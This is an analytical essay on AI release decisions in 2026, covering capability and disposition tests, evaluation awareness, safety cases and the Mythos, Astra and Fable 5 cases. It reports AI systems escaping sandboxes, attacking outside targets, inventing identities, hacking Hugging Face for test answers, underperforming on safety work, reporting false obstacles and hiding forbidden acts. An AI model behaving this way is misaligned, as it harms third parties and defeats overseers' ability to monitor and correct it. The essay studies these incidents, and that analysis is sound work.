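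One response is to look for a measure that never saturates. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives Kaplan's main evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

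The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including general capability indices, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research. This is more sensible than relying on loss alone, but a regulator would still have to use a good deal of judgment, such as in deciding how to weigh the measures when they conflict.

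After capability tests saturate, a developer can still apply a capability rule by treating a model as dangerous when the developer cannot show otherwise, as OpenAI has done. But the rule will then restrict some harmless models.

### Counting harmful acts

A disposition test puts a model in a situation where it could do something wrong, without asking it to, and counts how often it does. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company lists several such tests. They check whether an agent attacks systems outside its task, hides obstacles from the user, exceeds its permissions or obeys unauthorized requests from other agents. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools.)

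Testers often make these situations more extreme than ordinary use. Anthropic says that simulated high-stakes settings are likely to reveal behavior that rarely appears in tests with real users. It adds that there are too many ways to build such scenarios for any one research team to explore them all.

OpenAI monitors real work in addition to running fixed tests. In one case, it found that an agent had disabled security alerts because the agent thought an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to them. OpenAI also runs auditor agents that use large amounts of computing power to search for failures and change the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user.

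A single bad act shows that a model is capable of behaving badly unasked. A clean record shows much less, and some simple mathematics gives the limit. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in a fraction *p* of sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance that *n* of them contain no harmful act is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is the one for which

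> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3 harmful acts in 10,000 sessions. At that upper bound, 10 million real sessions would include about 3,000 harmful acts.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the rate | Acts this allows in 10 million sessions |
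|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 |

The hypothetical model introduced at the start committed a seriously harmful act once in every 100 million uses, or ten times a year. A test of 10,000 runs would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching such an act.

The bound is a worst case that the data allow, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. A developer can have other grounds for confidence, such as experience with similar models or an inspection of the model's internal workings. Auditor agents also find rare failures much faster than random sampling does, since they go looking for them. But a search of that kind gives no rate, because nobody knows how often real users will stumble into the situations that the auditor constructed. (Rare acts are also one reason why experts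 predict human violence so poorly.)

### Do the tests resemble real use?

The rule of three assumes that test sessions are a fair sample of real ones. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, undermines this assumption. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

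Suppose, at the extreme, that a clean run is no evidence if the model suspected a test. At that rate of suspicion, only 400 of 10,000 clean runs would count, and the upper bound would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400, or 75,000 acts in 10 million sessions. This assumption is too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, but it is hard to find out how often that happens.

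Anthropic has measured something closer to this by using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for it. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which were lower (better) for its larger recent models. Kaplan cautions that growing awareness of tests complicates this trend.

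In one OpenAI study, models that often reason about how they are being tested or graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite, because a model that suspects a test should behave better. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore rank models correctly even when the rates they give are wrong, which helps a developer choose between two versions but not decide whether either is safe enough.

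A model that wrongly believes it is being tested can harm real people. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that the victim relies on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated, and the incident supports their recommendation.

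The wording of a task can also change the result. In a separate simulated test by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside its authorized scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the behavior became much less frequent once the instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. A single figure for a model's disposition therefore depends on assumptions about how carefully users will write instructions.

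### Covert underperformance

In November 2026 OpenAI said its researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions on safety research and reporting obstacles that did not exist. This kind of misbehavior affects tests of both capability and disposition. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment in most of these sessions, and that the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

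OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capability versions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI excluded runs to test possible explanations for the gap. The gap was 5 percentage points without the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points when OpenAI also excluded those in which its reasoning stated an intention to hold back help secretly. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

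These results fit excessive caution better than a plan to obstruct safety work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, but could not rule out motives that did not appear in the written reasoning. In real internal use, explicit decisions to secretly withhold help were rare, occurring in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests.

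For capability testing, the gap in scores matters more than the motive behind it. If a policy set its threshold at 13% on this test, the same model would fall below it under one label and above it under the other. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for Astra, as quoted by the AI news site Transformer, that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. Reading Astra's reasoning helps less than it did with earlier models, because Astra followed instructions to alter that reasoning in 60.9% of cases on tasks with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

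A low capability score is reassuring only if the model didn't deliberately underperform, so interpreting it increasingly depends on knowing the model's disposition. A high score doesn't have this weakness, because a model can't write a working exploit, for example, without the ability to do so.

### Which arguments can clear a model?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument that a developer can make for an AI system's safety. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the system could cause one, but safeguards would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave as intended even though it could do otherwise. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have already proved credible, and it plays little part in release decisions today.

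Inability is the only one of these arguments that can clear a model without information about its disposition, its users or its filters. If a model adds nothing to a novice's chances of making a weapon, it makes no difference whether the novice gets past the refusal training. The argument applies equally to harm the model might start by itself. Inability is also the easiest for outsiders to check, at least while the tests are hard enough.

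Once a model can do the dangerous task, the argument that it is safe must rest on safeguards or on the model's trustworthiness. For misuse, it must rest mostly on safeguards, since a model that faithfully follows its user's intentions can still help an attacker. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes a safety case as an argument about a system in a particular setting. An argument from safeguards that works for vetted users may therefore fail for the public.

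Capability evidence thus defeats the inability argument, the developer's best one, without proving that the remaining arguments are inadequate. The capability rule treats that loss as decisive. The residual-risk rule lets the developer rely on other arguments instead, so the release decision depends on how good those are.

An outside review of Anthropic's August risk report suggests that tests of disposition are not yet very good. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment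 with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. But their finding agrees with the report's own cautious wording. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also acknowledges that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and that the relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

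If the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, each more capable model weakens the case that the risk is low, unless the other arguments for it improve as fast. Evidence of misconduct had already weakened that case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company had raised its risk rating from very low to low because recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

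### Would a capability rule penalize every useful model?

Critics of withholding models on capability evidence alone can reply that this rule would keep the most useful models from the public first, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Mozilla, for example, has used successive Claude models to secure Firefox, and Help Net Security quotes one of its engineers as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

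This objection is largely right about the capability rule in its pure form. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology. OpenAI released them with safeguards, as it had GPT-6 Astra. A rule that ignored safeguards would have kept all three from the public. Raising the threshold would help for a while, but every leading model eventually reaches a fixed threshold, and once the tests saturate, the rule also blocks models that nobody can show to be below it.

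The objection is much weaker if capability only triggers a demand for safeguards, because a developer can restrict part of what a model does. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1, the public version, look for flaws in source code, while filters block riskier work. The filters also stop some harmless requests, but developers can reduce this problem. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust.

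The objection does not support the disposition rule either. If any sign of a bad tendency were enough, that rule would also block the release of every useful model, since all five models that AISI tested for cheating did cheat. To avoid this, its supporters would have to set their own threshold for how much bad conduct is too much, and of what kind. They would then have to apply it to the rate of bad conduct, which is harder to measure than the ability to write a working exploit.

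## What did developers do in 2026 when a model's capabilities alarmed them?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and that had behaved better than its predecessors in most tests. Anthropic kept its model from the public and put a model of the same class on general sale about two months later. OpenAI held its model back for a few weeks and then released it. Both companies made these decisions because of the models' capabilities, though other decisions that year were responses to models' actual behavior.

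### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be far more capable than any it had built. It worried that such a model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it kept a new model out of its staff's coding tools for 24 hours while a small group tested the model's alignment.

The group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. It replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see how the model would have handled them, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The group found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic made the model available for internal use on February 24.

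The review missed the most worrying behavior, which Anthropic found only later by monitoring the model in real work. Anthropic says this happened because the 24-hour limit drew attention to blatant failures, the automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and the worst acts were rare. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it. If the rate were one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 sessions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

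Meanwhile, with little human steering, Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic also built a test from flaws that its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably and could exploit four different flaws, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

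In tests by outside evaluators, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a job that would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulated network had weak security and nobody defending it. The model failed in a second simulation, of systems that run industrial equipment, and found no new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox. But its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit, so an attacker with a larger computing budget might have got further.

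On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its cybersecurity skills. The company feared that a wide release would speed up attacks. Instead, it offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. They could use it only for cybersecurity work.

The partners got a less restricted model than the public would have. Anthropic monitored their requests for signs of misuse but did not block them, because a defender may need to write an exploit to learn whether a flaw is serious. In future models released to the public, Anthropic planned to block requests for things like computer worms, and most requests to develop exploits.

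In a footnote, Anthropic adds that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require its April decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Its assessment under that policy covered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and automated research, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from all of these to be low or very low. The assessment did not cover hacking by users.

The model's good disposition did not change the decision either. In adversarial tests, malicious users got it to cooperate less than half as often as Opus 4.6, whose rate was already very low. Under the disposition rule, these results gave no reason to withhold the model. Anthropic withheld it anyway while working on safeguards for later models. This decision best fits the residual-risk rule, because the company thought the risk was too high without filters it had yet to finish.

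### Why a better-aligned model can carry more risk

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by a significant margin on essentially every measure it had, but also believed that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who can be careful and still put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places.

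The comparison covers three effects. A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong. It also tends to solve problems in ways people find harder to follow, so they are less likely to notice a harmful step. Finally, people trust it with more work and access, and watch it less.

Each effect raises a different term in the product for model-initiated harm. As an invented example, suppose an older model does a million tasks a year and commits a harmful act in one of every 100,000, or ten a year. If reviewers miss one in ten of these acts and each missed act costs $1 million, the expected damage is $1 million a year.

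The new model commits harmful acts half as often, once in 200,000 tasks. But the company gives it three times as many tasks, so it commits 15 harmful acts. Reviewers now miss one in five, and each missed act costs $2 million, so the expected damage is $6 million, six times as high as before. To keep the damage at its old level, the developer would have had to make harmful acts 12 times rarer than they were with the old model.

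Anthropic's experience gives the argument some support. It noticed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a researcher had an early version try to break out of a closed-off computer and send a message. It succeeded and then, unasked, posted details of its method on public websites. In another case, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down everyone's evaluations of that kind despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish its tasks by reckless means and had no hidden goal of its own. Anthropic saw no incidents this severe with the final version.

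A company can avoid two of the three effects if it refuses to give a model more freedom just because the model has earned its trust, and keeps checking the work as closely as before. Anthropic acknowledges that it instead used Mythos Preview broadly, and often with more access and less human interaction than earlier models. The third effect, the extra damage per act, is harder to avoid because it comes from the same skill that makes the model useful.

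If the disposition rule only required a new model to misbehave less often than the last one, Mythos Preview would have passed, even though Anthropic thought the total risk had risen. To estimate total risk, a developer has to know what the model can do as well as how often it misbehaves.

Misalignment was not Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, though higher than before, and thought the benefits for defenders justified that risk. It urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless act could do damage that was hard to reverse.

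### One model in two forms

In June, Anthropic chose to release a Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters for risky requests. It offered the same underlying model to approved organizations as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. A government order later led to the shutdown of Fable 5.

The June release supports the view that the April decision depended on safeguards. Anthropic had built the kind of filters it described in April, without making the new model worse at hacking, and then judged that the public could have the rest of the model's abilities.

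The split protects against malicious users because Anthropic knows who has the less restricted version. It protects less against a model that oversteps by itself, since the model can attack a third party even when an honest organization has given it a legitimate task. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most were by Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 19 actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

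Anthropic responded by raising its estimate of the risk from misalignment, but in August it was still using Mythos 5 heavily for its own work, even though the model had attacked real people's software unasked. In April, by contrast, it had withheld a model with an excellent record because of what users might do with it.

### Astra before its release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests.

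A model reaches the Critical level if it can, without human help, break into many systems hardened against attack, or if it can attack them in new ways when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic had acted without any such requirement. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. It also extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety groups.

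By September 1 OpenAI had stronger evidence, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it moved from being unable to rule out Critical capability to believing that Astra had it. In the most direct tests, its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely deployed web browser and operating system and told it to find a way to break in. The experts supervised the work but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

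After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version people use, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours.

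Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, even when OpenAI gave it the least time to reason. This score is hard to interpret because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data, as OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one case, the model failed to exploit the flaw in the task and instead used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

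The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. Astra broke into browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, while its experts describe success against one browser and one operating system. A stricter reader could have concluded that Astra had not quite reached Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and rated Astra Critical, which brought demands for stronger safeguards.

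Results on the tests of conduct mostly moved in the other direction. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some tests of each kind.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| *Ability* | | |
| Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting flaws | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |
| Analyzing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% solved | 99.2% solved |
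| Breaking software of the kinds used to contain AI agents | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |
| *Conduct* | | |
| Working around a warning or barrier | 64% of runs | 19% of runs |
| Attacking a decoy system when the real task was too hard | 55.4% of runs | none |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Astra was better than Sol at breaking out of containment but less likely to overstep its limits. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and Anthropic had described Mythos Preview similarly in April. Neither company considered better alignment enough to justify releasing its model without further protection.

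### The delay and the safeguards

Capability evidence was only one cause of Astra's delay. After other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the break-in and Astra's possible capabilities. A spokesperson similarly said in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, that the release had slipped by some weeks because everything stopped after the break-in, and that OpenAI then took extra time on safety. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how long capability evidence alone would have delayed Astra.

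OpenAI prepared for both routes to harm. It trained Astra to refuse malicious users' requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. OpenAI also uses classifiers, which are separate programs that look for signs of abuse.

Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attackers would probably do worse, because they must also get past the classifiers, and repeated attempts may draw attention. But a high refusal rate alone does not justify release, especially when one working exploit can be enough.

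OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for misaligned acts whenever customers let it use tools, and the monitoring system can stop work that looks unauthorized. OpenAI estimated that similar monitoring inside the company takes about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities. At first it gave full access only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. More defenders would get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. This resembles Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos, though OpenAI kept one name for the model.

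OpenAI released Astra to the public on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. It could move faster than Anthropic partly because it had more practice with this kind of safeguard. It had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February and had strengthened its filters with each release. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was a sudden jump in capability, and Anthropic had no comparable filters ready for general use.

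### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra's conduct

On the day of the release, OpenAI also published some unfavorable results. AISI had placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. Nobody was harmed, because other AI models simulated the entire environment.

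When AISI made it clearer that the internet was out of bounds, the number fell to 2 of 500. Blaming the earlier behavior on unclear instructions is too generous, since a person taking a security exam would not need a rule against deceiving strangers and planting malicious code. That explanation also fits badly with Astra's written reasoning. In a set of runs more likely to lead to such behavior, the model always considered the limits of its task but often went beyond them. It frequently asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

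Alternatively, Astra may have known the situation was not real. It often considered this, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. AISI notes that its results would be much weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognized a simulation. But other companies' models had mistaken real systems for simulations and attacked them.

These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which Astra never attacked the decoy system. Both tests gave the model a hard task and a tempting but improper way around it, yet Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's runs. Its score clearly depends on how the test is set up. On September 9 OpenAI expanded its account to stress that the lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model will behave reliably elsewhere.

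Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of misbehavior in Astra. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of runs, depending on how long it could reason, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

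OpenAI had also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. It wrote that it would not accept further losses in monitorability beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that a model is aligned. It did not say what the limit was.

If the disposition rule blocked any model that attacks outsiders in more than 10% of AISI's runs, Astra would have failed with the first set of instructions and passed easily with the second. OpenAI relied instead on the improvement over Sol, the new safeguards and the monitoring. The improvement is a weak part of that case because behaving better than Sol was a low standard, given that Sol had taken part in a real break-in two months earlier.

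### When conduct prompted the decision

The July break-in led to the year's clearest decision based on models' conduct. According to OpenAI (2026), several models, including Sol and a more capable research prototype, left the closed-off test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. It found no sign that they had any aim beyond scoring well.

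OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. But Sol, which had taken part in the same attack, stayed on the market. Citing later tests, the company argued that the safeguards on its public products, which had been off during the evaluation, would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype, so shutting it down meant losing a research tool but no product.

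This comparison counts against a simple version of the disposition rule, in which evidence of harmful conduct is enough to withhold a model. Under that rule, OpenAI should have withdrawn Sol as well. It kept Sol available because it thought the remaining risk was acceptable with safeguards in place, and the same reasoning underlies the residual-risk rule for dangerous capabilities. Whether OpenAI was right depends on how well the safeguards work, since the break-in had proved that Sol could do serious damage and would do so under some conditions.

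Around the same time, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI found that such a model could learn the blind spots of the system that approved its actions and work around them. The company rebuilt its safeguards to check where a whole sequence of actions was leading, as well as each individual action. It also built new tests from the incidents it had seen.

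On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. Its assigned task was to identify the writer of a blog post. The incident seems to have done no damage, but OpenAI's response was much broader than in July. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training process had already correctly penalized the behavior.

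OpenAI classed the agent's behavior as misalignment but gave a different reason for the wider pause. It had argued that training was safe by assuming that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded, and the first assumption turned out to be false. That reason applies to every model trained in the same environment, however well it behaves, which explains why one agent's act stopped work on all of them.

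The monitoring did not work as intended either. In August OpenAI announced that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. In September the run did not stop automatically, people were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff need to practice a written rule like this one because it depends on them making decisions quickly.

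UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models on October 1, and that it now trains them without internet access. In Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI says it had AI agents search its own systems for weaknesses. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still connected the training environment to the outside, and these flaws gave them limited internet access.

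The pause was the most sweeping of the year, but it does not seem to have delayed new products. On September 22, OpenAI added two more GPT-6 models to its safety report, and on September 29 it added a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Treating public products differently from experimental models is defensible, because the products run with refusal training and filters that experimental models may lack.

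### Anthropic's "Model 2"

A company may also keep a model internal for reasons unrelated to danger. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the model was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

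Anthropic said that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release. The company did not claim that the model was too dangerous for the public, and customers were not waiting for a finished product, so this was not another case of withholding on capability evidence. A list of unreleased models is therefore weak evidence of a developer's caution unless the developer also gives its reasons.

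Model 2 still posed some risk because Anthropic used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. If it had been misaligned, keeping it from the public would not have protected Anthropic's own systems.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company argues that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might make a pause necessary. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of what Mythos 5 did in tests, unless Anthropic means that its guardrails work inside the company and did not apply to those tests. OpenAI's pause does not clearly show that it was more cautious, since it followed a break-in that stronger precautions might have prevented. Axios observes that both companies were slowing parts of their work but neither was stopping.

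### Is withholding a form of marketing?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful the model is. Many machine-learning researchers suspected OpenAI of seeking this publicity with GPT-2 in 2019. The suspicion is at least as reasonable for the models of 2026, because developers can now sell the restricted ability. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Giving selected infrastructure operators early access is a precaution, but it could also serve as an introductory offer to the customers OpenAI most wants.

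One argument that withholding a model is more than publicity is that it costs money. Dario Amodei has cited the delay of Mythos as an example of Anthropic's willingness to make costly choices for safety, and OpenAI says its stricter security brought great cost and delays to its research. The argument has some support, since a company that only wanted publicity could announce the danger and sell the model the same day. But neither company has published how much its delay cost, and waiting a few weeks may cost little compared with the value of the attention it brings.

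The test results are a better answer to the charge of promotion. Outside testers confirmed that Mythos Preview and Astra could carry out attacks that earlier models could not, and OpenAI reported the new software flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers. The companies also published unflattering facts, such as Mythos Preview's failure in the industrial simulation and Astra's attacks on outside targets. Other OpenAI models broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which is hard to dismiss as promotion.

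A company can have a commercial motive and still be right about what its model can do, so the motive does not show that the danger was invented. The motive matters more for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as descriptions of flaws that stay secret until someone fixes them.

Commercial pressure also pushes developers toward release, probably more strongly than toward withholding. Anthropic and OpenAI earn much more from a model on general release than from one that only a few partners can use, which gives them a reason to conclude that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI itself judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, and the model was on sale two days after the company announced this.

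## Can a government stop a release because of what a model can do?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. Officials feared what foreign users might do with the model, and did not claim that it had done anything on its own. They lifted the order 18 days later, and no court seems to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

### From voluntary review to a shutdown

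On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of advanced AI models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they planned to share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of hacking ability, without considering their conduct or safeguards.

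The order also said that nothing in its section on model releases authorized a mandatory license. That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but it doesn't stop them from using other laws.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The same source said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

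At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

On June 26 Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed blocked, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the worry is misuse by unvetted users.

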